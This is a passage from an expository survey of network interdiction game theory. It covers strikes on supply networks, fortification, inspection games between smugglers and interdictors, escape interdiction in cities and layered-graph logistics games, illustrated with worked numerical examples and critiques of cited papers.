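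Removing A–D is very damaging, but no single further strike can keep the remaining 5 units from reaching F. The arcs in the best pairs do less damage separately because supplies can still use one when the other is removed. A defender who protected A–D, the top of the list, would leave both pairs open to attack, while protecting D–F would block both. Likewise, in the minutes example, the shared stretch is the best single target, but the best pair is A and B. Striking A and B raises the quickest trip to 70 minutes, while striking the shared stretch and A raises it only to 65.

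Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026), in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*, work out when strikes reinforce each other, meaning each further strike does at least as much extra damage as it would have done alone, and when they weaken each other. For delays, the test is to trace every loop in the road network. If the traffic on two arcs runs opposite ways round a loop, the arcs belong to alternative routes, and strikes on them reinforce each other. For example, a strike on road A adds 10 minutes and a strike on road B adds none, but striking both adds 30. If the traffic runs the same way round, the arcs lie one after the other on the same route, and strikes on them weaken each other. After a strike on road A, a second strike further along it would add nothing, because the supplier has already moved to B. No loop contains both the shared stretch and road A, so their delays of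 15 and 10 minutes add up to 25.

Flow behaves similarly, although the test uses paths with no source or sink between their endpoints. If a bridge of capacity 10 feeds two roads of capacity 8 each, losing one road reduces the flow by 2 units and losing the second reduces it by another 8. Once the bridge is cut, cutting a road has no further effect.

These patterns hold for all capacities or travel times only if every pair of arcs that the interdictor can attack passes the same test, and a dense road grid will often contain pairs of both kinds. Where a pattern holds, Zhou and colleagues use it to add constraints that make the solution about ten times faster. The pattern also indicates when the interdictor can safely choose targets one at a time, as Durbin's program did. That method works fairly well if strikes weaken each other, but it can produce a plan far worse than the best one if they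 reinforce each other.

### Fortifying before the strike

If the supplier can protect some arcs in advance, the game has three stages. In the delay version, the supplier first fortifies arcs to minimise the delay after the worst attack. The interdictor then attacks unprotected arcs to maximise that delay, and the supplier takes the quickest remaining route. These are called defender-attacker-defender models, or defender-attacker-operator models when the protector and the traffic manager have separate names.

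In the minutes example, a supplier facing one strike should fortify the shared stretch. The interdictor's best reply is then to hit A, which makes the trip 50 minutes. If the interdictor has two strikes, it can hit both A and B, and the trip takes 70 minutes, the same as with no protection. Fortifying A instead limits the trip to 55 minutes. The best place for a single fortification therefore depends on the interdictor's budget.

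Cappanera and Scaparra solve the shortest-path version by searching a tree of protection plans. Any such search can skip plans that protect no arc of the worst attack, since the interdictor can still carry out that attack in full.

Billingham and Martinez use two loops. The inner loop finds the worst attack on a given set of defences, and the outer loop adds that attack to a list and looks for defences that do well against every attack on the list. They applied the method to moving more than 2,000 items of military equipment and ammunition from US bases to ports, on a network of about 3,800 nodes and 5,200 arcs. An attacker with a very small budget could cause enough delay to put military objectives at risk, but even fewer defences removed much of the delay. Outsiders cannot check the detailed results because they are sensitive. Experts estimated the delay each attack would cause, although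 Billingham and Martinez report that moderate changes to the inputs did not overturn the results.

### Chance in place of an opponent

*Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Cormican, Morton and Wood, 1998) models strikes that can fail. The interdictor chooses targets to minimise the average maximum flow that remains, but chance decides whether each strike succeeds. This can make it worthwhile to strike two arcs on the same route, which would be wasteful if every strike were certain to succeed. Suppose a single route carries 10 units over two bridges, one after the other, and each strike has an even chance of success. One strike leaves 5 units on average, and a strike on each bridge leaves 2.5.

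Salmerón, Wood and Morton's 2009 model of military sealift, the movement of cargo by ship, treats attacks as random scenarios with given probabilities rather than as an opponent's choices. The planner looks for the shipping plan that does best on average. Suppose a cargo takes 10 days through one port and 12 through another, and an attack would add 10 days. If the planner puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent for the first port and 5 per cent for the second, the average times are 13 days and 12.5, so the planner chooses the second port.

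In a scenario model, the chance of attack at the second port stays at 5 per cent however much cargo moves there. A real opponent that noticed the extra cargo could move its attacks there too. The approach therefore suits threats that do not respond to the plan, or cannot respond in time. Someone must also supply the probabilities, whereas a game with mixed strategies produces them as part of the solution. However, a scenario model does not assume that the enemy always finds the most damaging attack.

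### An interdictor unsure of the network

In Wood's model, the interdictor knows every arc and its capacity. Cormican and colleagues extended their model to uncertain capacities, and *Robust Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Considering Uncertainties in Arc Capacity* (2024) adds uncertainty about the resources each strike will require. Gupta and colleagues treat the layout itself as unknown. They studied the drug trade from Colombia to Mexico, using a proposed network of 156 nodes and 1,006 arcs and estimates of the traffic through 22 regions. They generated 2,560 possible networks and kept the 230 whose flows differed from the regional estimates by no more than 50 per cent on average.

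They then found the best nodes to block in each network. These targets overlapped little between networks when the budget was small, and more as it grew. An interdictor with few resources therefore depends most on knowing the true network. Gupta and colleagues also computed a single robust plan, which minimises the largest flow that remains in any of the 230 networks. They describe it as near-optimal at low budgets because the flow it leaves lies within the range of flows that the separate best plans leave. This is limited evidence, since a plan within that range can still do much worse in a particular network than that network's best plan. At higher budgets, the robust plan did worse than the separate plans.

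### An interdictor with supply lines of its own

Leader-follower models usually treat the interdictor's own needs as part of its budget. In Yeh's model, the interdictor must also supply every node it blocks, from depots of limited capacity and by routes that avoid the traveller's path. The paper corrects the supply rule in a model that Yeh and colleagues published in 2025. That rule kept the interdictor's supplies off the traveller's shortest path but didn't specify which path to avoid when several were equally short. In one small network, the cost of supplying a node was 7 or 9 depending on which of two equally short paths the software picked. Under the corrected rule, supplies avoid every arc on any shortest path.

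Yeh also used Israeli and Wood's dual program to check the earlier study's heuristic. Using free software, the program found the greatest possible delay, with proof, on all 18 of the smaller test grids, 17 of them in under ten seconds. The heuristic's published average delays were 3.55 per cent lower. On the 18 larger grids, the program found good plans but could not prove them optimal in the time allowed. The model's objective multiplies the cost of supply by 0.001, so supply mostly matters when choosing between plans that delay the traveller equally.

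### When the supplier cannot see the damage

Billingham and Martinez describe players with "full, open knowledge of each other's moves, as in chess". The supplier therefore knows about all the damage before anything sets out. In the minutes example, a supplier that sees the damage can keep the trip to 55 minutes after one strike, but one that always takes road A because it is normally quicker needs 70 minutes if the interdictor hits A. Against the second supplier, the interdictor's best target is A rather than the shared stretch, so a planner who used the standard model would expect the wrong strike and underestimate the delay.

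The error for flows is in the same direction. Wood's program gives the amount that a fully informed supplier can deliver, which may be more than an uninformed one can. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that the ratio between the two amounts is at most the number of strikes plus one. If the program gives 90 tons after two strikes, a supplier that must fix its shipments in advance can still deliver at least 30 on average, but perhaps no more.

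In some models, the two sides know different things. *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information* studies this case for the delay problem and reduces it to a linear integer program. In its tests, accounting for the difference improved the objective over the model where both sides know the same things. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* keeps the traveller fully informed and instead gives the interdictor incomplete knowledge of the network over repeated rounds.

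Adding time strengthens the assumption that the supplier knows the strikes before choosing routes. *Efficiently Interdicting a Time-Expanded Transshipment Network* (Derbes, 1997) studied supplies moving through a network in which a route specifies when goods move as well as where. If the interdictor fixes a whole schedule of strikes and the supplier then finds the maximum flow over all the time steps, the supplier plans Monday's convoys knowing about Thursday's strikes.

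How much this matters depends on the kind of attack. A destroyed bridge usually stays destroyed long enough for drivers to hear about it and take another road, so the leader-follower model fits it fairly well. The first convoy to drive into an ambush learns of it too late to reroute.

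## Hidden routes and inspection points, from 1995

A supplier that cannot see where the interdictor is waiting can still make its route hard to predict. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood worked out the best way to do this across a network. A traveller picks a path between two nodes, an interdictor sets up an inspection point on one arc, and neither sees the other's choice. If the path includes the inspected arc e, the interdictor detects the traveller with a known probability p(e). Otherwise the traveller gets through. The interdictor represents US and allied forces looking for drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

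*Attrition Game Models with Asymmetric Information on a Network* (Hohzaki and Sunaga, 2016) traces such games to Dresher, who studied how well on-site inspections would work under arms reduction treaties. In the 1980s and 1990s, the drug trade prompted other authors to model games between customs officers and smugglers, usually with several rounds but no network.

### Turning detection into capacity

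A table of the game would need a row for every path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Washburn and Wood avoid listing them by turning the game into a maximum flow problem. *Conflito em redes* (Machado and Sinotti, 2004) sets out the algebra.

Let f(e) be the probability that the supplier's path uses arc e. If the interdictor inspects that arc, it detects the supplier with probability p(e)·f(e). The supplier wants the largest of these products, v, to be as small as possible. Every arc must then satisfy

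p(e)·f(e) ≤ v, or equivalently f(e)/v ≤ 1/p(e).

The probabilities f(e) behave like a flow. They add up to 1 at the source, and at every intermediate node as much arrives as leaves. Dividing them by v gives a flow with a total of 1/v, and the inequality says that this flow fits into a network where each arc has a capacity of 1/p(e). Making v as small as possible therefore means making the flow as large as possible. If F is the maximum flow,

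value of the game = 1/F.

The interdictor's best strategy comes from the minimum cut of the same network. The interdictor inspects each arc e of the cut with probability 1/(p(e)·F), and these probabilities add up to 1 because the capacities in a minimum cut add up to F. Every path has to cross the cut, and the probability of detection on the arc where it crosses is p(e) × 1/(p(e)·F) = 1/F. The interdictor can therefore guarantee a detection probability of at least 1/F, and the supplier can keep it from going any higher.

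Suppose only two bridges cross a river, with detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The bridges' capacities are 2 and 4, so F is 6 and the interdictor detects one trip in six. Both sides choose the second bridge two times out of three. The interdictor inspects there more often, even though its inspections are less likely to succeed, because most of the traffic goes there.

### Where an extra entry or exit helps

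Suppose a supplier can start from any of three entry points and finish at either of two exits. One road leads in from each entry point and one leads out to each exit, with a dense network of roads in between. The detection probability is 0.6 on every road, so each has a capacity of 1/0.6, or 1⅔. Artificial arcs join the entry points to one source and the exits to one sink, as in Durbin's road model.

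The three entry roads have a combined capacity of 5, and the two exit roads have a combined capacity of 3⅓. The exits are therefore the minimum cut, and the probability of detection is 1 ÷ 3⅓ = 0.3. The interdictor watches each exit half the time. If it watched the entry roads instead, it would be at the right one only a third of the time, and the probability of detection would fall to 0.2.

| Entries | Exits | Capacity of entry roads | Capacity of exit roads | Probability of detection |
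|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3⅓ | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6⅔ | 3⅓ | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 6⅔ | 5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6⅔ | 6⅔ | 0.15 |

A fourth entry point doesn't help the supplier, because the interdictor is already waiting at the exits. A third exit reduces the probability of detection to 0.2. The entry roads and the exit roads are then both minimum cuts, so the supplier needs a new road at each end to reduce it further. In general, a new entry or exit helps only if it adds capacity to every minimum cut.

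A new exit also has to be in the right place. If every route to the exits crosses one bridge, where the detection probability is again 0.6, the interdictor watches the bridge, and the overall detection probability stays at 0.6 however many exits lie beyond it. A new exit on the near side of the bridge would halve that. Making an existing exit safer can work as well as opening another. In the original example, halving the detection probability at one exit doubles its capacity and lowers the overall detection probability to 0.2, as adding a third exit would.

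All this assumes that the supplier can choose any exit. Machado and Sinotti study a traveller who must use each entry and exit for a fixed share of trips, which suits cases where analysts can estimate how much each place produces and consumes. Suppose that three quarters of the trips in the example must end at exit 1. An interdictor that always watches exit 1 then detects 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 of all trips. Adding a third exit does not lower this share if three quarters of trips must still end at exit 1.

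With fixed shares, a single maximum flow calculation is no longer enough. Machado and Sinotti start from an upper limit on the total flow and give each artificial arc its share of that limit as a capacity. If the maximum flow reaches the limit, the flow matches the fixed shares and the search ends. Otherwise, the flow just found becomes the new limit and the calculation is repeated. They report good results on a medium-sized network with about 58,000 routes.

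### Hidden and visible inspectors

The same calculation sometimes works for several inspection teams. With three entries and three exits, two teams that pick different exits at random detect 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 of the trips, twice as many as one team. Three teams cover every exit and detect 0.6 of the trips. The simple multiplication doesn't work for a fourth team, because no uninspected exit is left.

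*Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Nehme, 2009) compares hidden and visible radiation detectors at border checkpoints. If the smuggler can see the detectors, the two sides play a leader-follower game. To keep the locations hidden, the interdictor could put identical boxes at every checkpoint and real detectors in only some of them. In the example with three exits, a single hidden team detects one trip in five, but a visible team would detect none because the supplier would use another exit.

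Visible detectors work better when there are enough of them to cover a whole region. Nehme modelled 136 road crossings into the United States and found that the smuggler's chances fell sharply whenever the budget was large enough to equip an entire cluster of checkpoints. When it could equip only part of a cluster, a smuggler could often find an unequipped crossing nearby.

Hidden detectors make the game larger because the interdictor may have to randomise over many placements, and there are more than 10²⁰ ways to place 20 detectors at 100 checkpoints. But Nehme shows that if all detectors cost the same, a linear program of manageable size gives the value of the game. The dissertation also models a mixture of visible and hidden detectors. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) extends the idea to detectors that each watch several parts of a network and an opponent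 who can target several parts at once.

### The logistics game

Washburn and Wood count only whether the traveller gets caught, so their model does not penalise a long detour. Atkinson, Kress and Szechtman give each route its own reward in *To Catch an Intruder* (2017), a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Their model is a type of "logistics game", which they trace to a 1954 paper by D. W. Blackett. The supplier picks one of several separate routes and the interdictor patrols one. Route i has a reward r(i), the expected revenue at the destination minus the cost of the trip. If both sides choose route i, the interdictor intercepts the supplier with probability c(i), and an intercepted supplier loses the reward.

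If the interdictor patrols route i with probability q(i), a supplier who takes that route averages r(i)·(1 − c(i)·q(i)). The interdictor starts with the route that has the highest reward and patrols it until its average falls to the reward of the next best route. It then patrols both, keeping their averages equal, and adds further routes in the same way until it has no patrol time left. The average at which it stops, k, is the value of the game:

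k = (Σ 1/c(i) − 1) / Σ 1/(c(i)·r(i)),

where the sums run over the routes in use. The interdictor patrols each of these with probability (1 − k/r(i))/c(i). The supplier takes each with a probability proportional to 1/(r(i)·c(i)). Neither side uses the remaining routes, because even without a patrol they pay no more than k. The game of two roads and one block is the case where c(i) is always 1, and the formula gives its value of 3/4.

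Atkinson and colleagues work through several examples with four routes. In one, the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and every interception probability is 0.5:

| Reward | Supplier takes route | Interdictor patrols route |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The supplier averages 2.57, more than it could get from the third route even if nobody patrolled it. In another example the rewards are the same but the interception probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and both sides use the first route every time. The supplier has no reason to hide its choice, because it still averages 3.2 with a permanent patrol on that route, while the second route would yield only 3 even if it were completely safe.

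When all the rewards are equal, the game becomes Washburn and Wood's game for parallel roads. With the same four interception probabilities, both sides choose the 0.2 route 48 per cent of the time and the 0.8 route 12 per cent of the time. If the interdictor gets better at catching traffic on a route, it patrols that route less.

Atkinson and colleagues also let each side invest in the routes before the game begins, the supplier in stealth and the interdictor in sensors. Under fairly general conditions, the supplier should put its whole budget into one route. Suppose three equally rewarding routes each have an interception probability of 0.6, and each unit of investment in a route halves that route's probability. Spreading three units evenly reduces the overall chance of interception from 0.2 to 0.1. Spending all three on one route reduces it to 0.06, because the supplier can then send most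 of its traffic that way.

One weakness of the model, at least for supply convoys, is that it leaves out the loss of the vehicle and crew. An intercepted supplier scores zero, the same as one that stayed at home.

### What the interdictor gains by randomising

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, against a supplier that ships in bulk, an interdictor that randomises its targets and keeps its choice secret achieves the same result as one that sees the whole shipping plan before choosing.

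The size of the gain also depends on whether goods can change roads on the way. In an example adapted from their paper, 60 roads of capacity 1 and one of capacity 90 lead from a depot to a junction, and three roads of unlimited capacity lead from there to the front. The interdictor can remove two roads.

- If the supplier sees the damage before shipping, the interdictor's best choice is the road of capacity 90 and one narrow road, and 59 units arrive.
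- If the supplier has to fix the load of every road in advance, but drivers at the junction can take over space that others have left unused, it plans 50 units for each of the three wide roads. An interdictor that removes two of these at random leaves 50.
- If every truck must keep to its assigned route from start to finish, the interdictor can remove the road of capacity 90 and one of the wide roads. The 60 units on the narrow roads then lose a third of their number at the junction, and 40 arrive.

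Randomising thus reduces this supplier's deliveries by 9 units if its drivers can switch roads and by 19 if they cannot. Bertsimas and colleagues show that switching roads can multiply deliveries by at most Γ, the number of strikes, so it makes no difference when there is only one strike.

With one strike, a linear program quickly finds the best odds. With two or more, the problem is NP-hard if drivers must keep to fixed routes. If they can switch routes, the problem stays manageable for any fixed number of strikes, although the computation grows quickly as that number rises.

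Bertsimas and colleagues also offer a simple rule for the supplier. The supplier limits the load on every arc to some amount θ, so that Γ strikes can destroy at most Γ·θ, and chooses θ to make the total load minus Γ·θ as large as possible. In the example, the best θ is 30. The supplier ships 90 units and is sure of delivering 30, a quarter less than the 40 it could average with the best fixed routes. For two strikes, the shortfall under this rule is never more than a quarter.

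### A convoy that travels once

A commander with one convoy to send may object that averages only matter to people who make the trip many times, and game theorists have raised the same point. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) notes that mixed strategies are usually justified by the long-run average over many rounds, and looks instead at the random result of a single round. *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* (2020) argues that players who meet only once cannot build up a larger total by following the best average, and proposes an equilibrium based on probabilities rather than expected payoffs.

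The objection hardly applies to Washburn and Wood's game, where the payoff is already the probability of detection on a single trip. With three entries and two exits, a supplier that follows the equilibrium faces at most a 0.3 chance of detection on its only run, wherever the interdictor waits and even if the interdictor knows the odds of the supplier taking each route. A trip has only two possible results, so a cautious supplier and a reckless one both want that chance to be as low as possible. Wooders and Shachat, in *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games*, prove a similar result for a series of such games. If the players' preferences over the overall results meet a natural condition, their attitudes to risk do not affect equilibrium play in any round.

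The guarantee applies before the draw. If the supplier draws exit 1 and the interdictor is there, the chance of detection is 0.6. A commander who rejects the draw whenever exit 1 looks dangerous changes the odds, and an interdictor that knows this can wait at exit 2. The guarantee also depends on the detection probabilities. If the true probability at exit 1 is 0.9, a supplier that still divides its trips equally could face a 0.45 chance of detection. If it knew this, it would use exit 1 only 40 per cent of the time and face a 0.36 chance.

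Even with correct figures, the supplier still has a 0.3 chance of losing the convoy on each trip. Over ten trips against an interdictor playing its best strategy, it loses three convoys on average and has only about a 3 per cent chance of losing none. An army that cannot accept a single loss needs another exit or fewer inspectors against it, because changing the odds with which it picks each route cannot lower the risk further.

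The objection is stronger in the logistics game, where a trip can have more than two results. In the example with rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two routes in use both average a reward of 2.57 against the interdictor's best patrols, but a convoy arrives 64 per cent of the time on the first and 86 per cent on the second. A supplier that needs one convoy to arrive, whatever the reward, would prefer the second. But it cannot safely take that route every time, because the interdictor could move there and cut the chance of arrival to 50 per cent. It should treat all the rewards as equal and solve the game again, which leads it to take each of the four routes a quarter of the time and arrive with a probability of at least 87.5 per cent.

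In *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction*, Sadana and Delage (2020) model a risk-averse interdictor that is unsure of the arcs' capacities and wants to limit the average flow in the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. The supplier sees the strikes before shipping, so randomising protects the interdictor only against its own uncertainty. A fixed plan was often best. Where randomising helped, it improved the interdictor's objective by 4 per cent on average, and by as much as 19 per cent on average in tests on new data.

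An interdictor that can divide its forces may not need to randomise their placement. In the model that Hohzaki and Sunaga build on, a party of travellers loses some of its members to each group of defenders it meets, and the rest continue. Suppose a convoy of 100 trucks must leave by one of two exits, and each of ten defenders can destroy two trucks. If all ten defenders wait at an exit chosen at random, the convoy loses either 20 trucks or none, with an average loss of ten. If five wait at each exit, it always loses ten.

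The supplier still has to keep its route secret. Hohzaki and Sunaga also study defenders who learn partway through the trip where the travellers are and which way they will go next. These defenders put everyone they have left on the most dangerous arc ahead. If the ten defenders learned the convoy's exit in time to gather there, they would destroy 20 trucks instead of ten.

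## Moving interdictors, entry points and exits, from 2017

Defenders who learn which exit a convoy is heading for still have to reach it first. Most interdiction models leave out this journey and assume the interdictor is already on its chosen arc when the supplier arrives. In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý and colleagues criticise this as "teleporting". They also criticise many security games for the reverse simplification, in which the defender follows a realistic schedule but the attacker appears at the target without travelling.

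How much this matters depends on the interdictor. A team that takes up its position the night before a convoy leaves can choose any checkpoint, and Washburn and Wood's model describes this case well. A patrol that sets out at the same time as the convoy can reach only some places in time, and each place it leaves becomes safe again.

The complaint does not apply to the earlier *Iterative Game-theoretic Route Selection for Hostile Area Transit and Patrolling* (Vaněk, Jakob and colleagues, 2011), in which both sides move. In its transit game, an evader crosses an area from any entry node to any exit node, while a patroller moves through it at the same speed and has to keep returning to a base. Neither knows where the other is until they meet. In an example on the streets of northern Taipei, with one entry, two exits and the base in the middle, the patroller intercepts the evader with a probability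 of 0.146. Both sides also move in the older infiltration games, which *Security Games with Mobile Patrollers* (Vaněk, 2011) names as the closest relatives of this model.

### The escape interdiction game

*Optimal Escape Interdiction on Transportation Networks* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2017) models a criminal's escape through a city, such as after a bank robbery, and gives each road its own travel time. The fugitive's task is much like a supplier's, except that both sides know where the run starts. The fugitive also knows where the police teams start. The police have to guess the fugitive's route and exit.

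The exits are junctions at the edge of the map, each with a road to the same extra node, which represents the outside world. The police can wait at an exit but cannot enter the outside world, so a fugitive who reaches that node has escaped. Adding an exit can never hurt the fugitive, who can ignore it.

Travel times depend on traffic. A road that takes T minutes when empty takes

T·(1 + 0.15·(f/C)⁴)

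minutes when it carries a flow f and has a capacity C. A road filled to capacity is therefore 15 per cent slower than an empty one, and a road with twice that flow takes 3.4 times as long. The flows stay constant during the chase.

Each police team's plan is a list of junctions with arrival and departure times. The fugitive's plan is a path with a time for each junction, and the fugitive may drive more slowly than the traffic allows. A team captures the fugitive if the fugitive reaches a junction while the team is there. Neither side sees the other before a capture. The fugitive's payoff is 1 for an escape and 0 for a capture.

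A fugitive can benefit from driving slowly if a police team will later leave its junction. If a team guards a junction until minute 5 and then leaves, a fugitive who could get there at minute 4 should arrive at minute 6 instead. Zhang and colleagues prove that slowing down never helps if every team drives to one junction and stays there, because a later arrival only gives the police more time to get into position. They use this result to build a simpler game, in which each team guards one junction and the fugitive always drives at full speed. In most of their tests, the simpler game produced police plans about as good as those from the full game. This suggests that most of the benefit came from working out which junctions a team could reach before the fugitive, and little from moving teams during the chase.

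The tests used artificial street grids, typically with 64 junctions, ten exits and four police teams, and varied the number of exits from 6 to 22. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used an extension of Washburn and Wood's minimum-cut method that ignores travel time. It did worst in every comparison, and it still did worse than the full method when the full method was given travel times that were wrong by up to 15 per cent. Ignoring travel time was bound to hurt its results, because the outcome depends on who arrives first, but the gap was large.

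### The 2026 successor

Samanta, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *MLN-EIGS*, play a version of this game on a map of central Kolkata with 461 nodes and 1,020 one-way arcs. Four police teams try to stop a fugitive from reaching either of two exits within a time limit. The model contains a copy of the road network for each time step, as did *Solving a Stackelberg Game on Transportation Networks in a Dynamic Crime Scenario* (2024). A road that takes three steps to travel joins a junction in one copy to the next junction three copies later. Samanta and colleagues keep travel times fixed, although their title calls the network dynamic, and leave real-time traffic to future work.

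In Samanta and colleagues' game, the police first commit to a mixed strategy, and the fugitive then picks a route knowing the probabilities. They consider this more realistic than the earlier zero-sum games. But their game is also zero-sum, since an escape for the fugitive is a failure for the police. The minimax theorem therefore applies, and the police do no worse by revealing the probabilities.

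The copies make it easy to calculate the fugitive's best route. If P(n,t) is the probability that the police are at junction n at time t, the model takes the chance of escape along a route to be

the product of (1 − P(n,t)) over all the junctions and times on the route.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so finding the best route becomes an ordinary shortest-path problem. However, the formula assumes that meetings at different junctions are independent, and they usually are not. Suppose a police team is equally likely to patrol the north road or the south road, and would meet any car on its road at two junctions. A fugitive on the north road escapes half the time, because the team is on the south road half the time, but the formula multiplies the 1/2 chance of escape at each junction and gives 1/4.

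Samanta and colleagues compared their new method with an exact one on 25 cases. In 13 of these, the fugitive had no route to an exit within the time limit, so the exact method stopped at once. The new method still gave interception probabilities between 0.396 and 0.907 for these cases, which are hard to interpret when escape is impossible. Of the other 12 cases, the two methods gave the same probability in seven, and the new method's probability was too low by 0.086 to 0.385 in five. Two pairs of cases had identical inputs but different results, 0.615 and 1 in one pair and 0.792 and 1 in the other.

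The paper describes the new method's results as close to the exact ones, which is generous. Every exact answer was also 0 or 1, so the tests include no case with an uncertain exact outcome. The tests are better evidence of speed, since the new method was about two to eleven times faster on the 12 feasible cases.

### Unrolling a map into a layered graph

Černý and colleagues adapt the chase to supply. In their logistical interdiction game, the supplier can choose among several entry points.

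The game takes place on a layered graph, with one layer for each time step and a copy of every place in each layer. Every arc leads from one layer to the next, and an arc from a place to its own copy represents waiting. Černý and colleagues call this construction "unrolling" the map. On real maps, they split long roads into short sections so that each step covers about the same distance.

Suppose a convoy has to cross a bridge on its way from a depot to the front. If it leaves immediately, its path is depot at time 0, bridge at time 1, front at time 2. If it waits one step, its path is depot at time 0, depot at time 1, bridge at time 2, front at time 3. An interdictor that is on the bridge at time 1 and gone by time 2 catches the convoy only if the convoy leaves immediately. Both paths follow the same road on the original map, so they would be identical in a model without time.

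Unrolling keeps the model small. With 25 places and ten steps, the graph needs 11 layers and about 275 nodes. If each place offered five moves, including staying put, there would be nearly ten million paths through those nodes.

Both sides use the same nodes, but each has its own arcs. A modeller can therefore close a road to one side, or let a fast interdictor cover in one step a distance that takes the supplier several steps. Černý and colleagues use separate arcs in a related game about poaching, in which rangers drive along paved roads and poachers walk.

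The first layer contains only an artificial start node, with an arc to each entry point. The supplier first chooses one of these arcs and keeps the choice secret, like the rest of the path. The start node resembles the artificial source in Durbin's road model. The interdictor can also have several possible starting positions.

The interdictor catches the supplier if both are at the same node at the same moment. Under this rule alone, a convoy and a patrol driving towards each other could swap places without meeting. Vaněk and colleagues count such a crossing as an encounter. A modeller using a layered graph can do the same by choosing which pairs of arcs are close enough for an interception. This choice can also give the interdictor a weapon or sensor with some range.

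A harder limit is that the interdictor follows only one path, whereas Zhang and colleagues had several police teams. Representing two teams as one player would require each node to record both positions, so 25 places would become 625 pairs.

### Exits and end nodes

The interdictor can wait at an exit, as at any other place on the map. If the supplier has only one exit and the interdictor can get there first, nothing gets through, just as when every route crosses a single guarded bridge where detection is certain.

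A convoy that reaches an exit moves on to an end node, which the interdictor cannot enter. Without end nodes, a convoy that had delivered its goods would remain a target until the game ended. Every path runs through all the layers, so its length does not show when the convoy arrived. Černý and colleagues therefore use a separate end node for each possible arrival time and attach the payoff to it.

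These end nodes record when a convoy arrived but not where, so all exits are worth the same. To value them differently, a modeller could add an end node for each combination of exit and time.

### The delay factor

If the convoy reaches an exit at time t without meeting the interdictor, the payoff is

γᵗ,

where γ is the delay factor, the number by which each time step multiplies the worth of a delivery. The payoff is 0 if the interdictor catches the convoy or if it has not arrived by the horizon, the last time step of the game. An arrival exactly at the horizon still counts.

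With γ = 1, every arrival before the horizon is worth 1, so the value of the game is the probability of a safe arrival. With γ below 1, later deliveries are worth less. A delivery loses half its worth about every 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9 and about every 69 steps at γ = 0.99. Černý and colleagues reserve the name "logistical interdiction" for games with γ below 1, because delayed shipments in a war lead to deaths.

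When γ is above 1, the payoff grows with time, so the mover wants to leave as late as possible without being caught. Černý and colleagues call this a persistent threat game. It could describe a raiding party that does damage for as long as it stays, or a hacker who keeps stealing secrets from a network.

The right γ depends on the length of a step. A modeller who halves the step must replace a γ of 0.9 with its square root, about 0.95, to describe the same urgency. Lateness and accidents also affect the average payoff in the same way, since a convoy with a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in each step has the same average payoff as one whose cargo loses 10 per cent of its value in each step.

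The formula assumes that each step of delay removes the same proportion of what is left. But a front with three days' stock would suffer little from a one-day delay and might collapse after four days. A strict horizon with γ = 1 would describe that front better. In the police version of these games, *GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the horizon a physical meaning, as the time by which the pursuers can block every exit, and an evader who is still on the map then has lost.

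Delay has a different effect in *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026), where evaders score 1 for an escape and lose 1 for a capture, and a discount factor shrinks both amounts over time. An evader that is certain to be caught therefore gains by delaying capture. A supplier in the logistical interdiction game has no such reason to delay, because capture scores 0 whenever it happens.

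### Three roads

Suppose three separate roads lead to the front. Two take 2 steps and the third takes 4. The interdictor picks one road and stops every convoy on it. A safe trip is worth γ² on a short road and γ⁴ on the long one.

If the supplier uses only the short roads, each half the time, it averages γ²/2. At γ = 0.5 this is 0.125, while the long road is worth only 0.0625 even when unguarded, so the supplier never takes it.

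The long road becomes useful once an unguarded trip on it is worth more than the short roads pay on average:

γ⁴ > γ²/2, so γ² > 1/2 and γ > 0.71 or so.

At γ = 0.9, a safe trip is worth 0.81 on either short road and 0.656 on the long one. As in the logistics game of Atkinson and colleagues, the supplier chooses each road with probability proportional to the reciprocal of its worth, so that the interdictor has no best target. The reciprocals are 1.23, 1.23 and 1.52, which sum to 3.99, so the probabilities are about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. Each road then contributes 1/3.99, or about 0.25, to the average payoff. The interdictor can remove only one of these contributions, so two remain and the value of the game is about 0.50.

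| γ | Supplier takes each short road | Supplier takes long road | Interdictor guards each short road | Interdictor guards long road | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The supplier's use of the long road jumps from zero to almost half of all trips just above γ = 0.71, then falls as γ rises. The long road is worth so little at first that the interdictor hardly guards it, and only heavy traffic there would draw the interdictor away from the short roads.

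The value equals the chance of arrival only when γ is 1. At γ = 0.9, about 67 per cent of convoys get through, but even the fastest delivery is worth only 0.81.

Only differences in travel time affect the odds. If every road were ten steps longer, all three payoffs would shrink by the same factor. At γ = 0.9 the value would fall from 0.50 to 0.17, but both sides would play as before. A horizon of 3 steps, however, would rule out the long road and reduce the value to 0.405.

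When γ is above 1, a supplier that is allowed to wait would delay its arrival until the horizon, whichever road it took. The three roads would then be worth the same, and the supplier would use each a third of the time.

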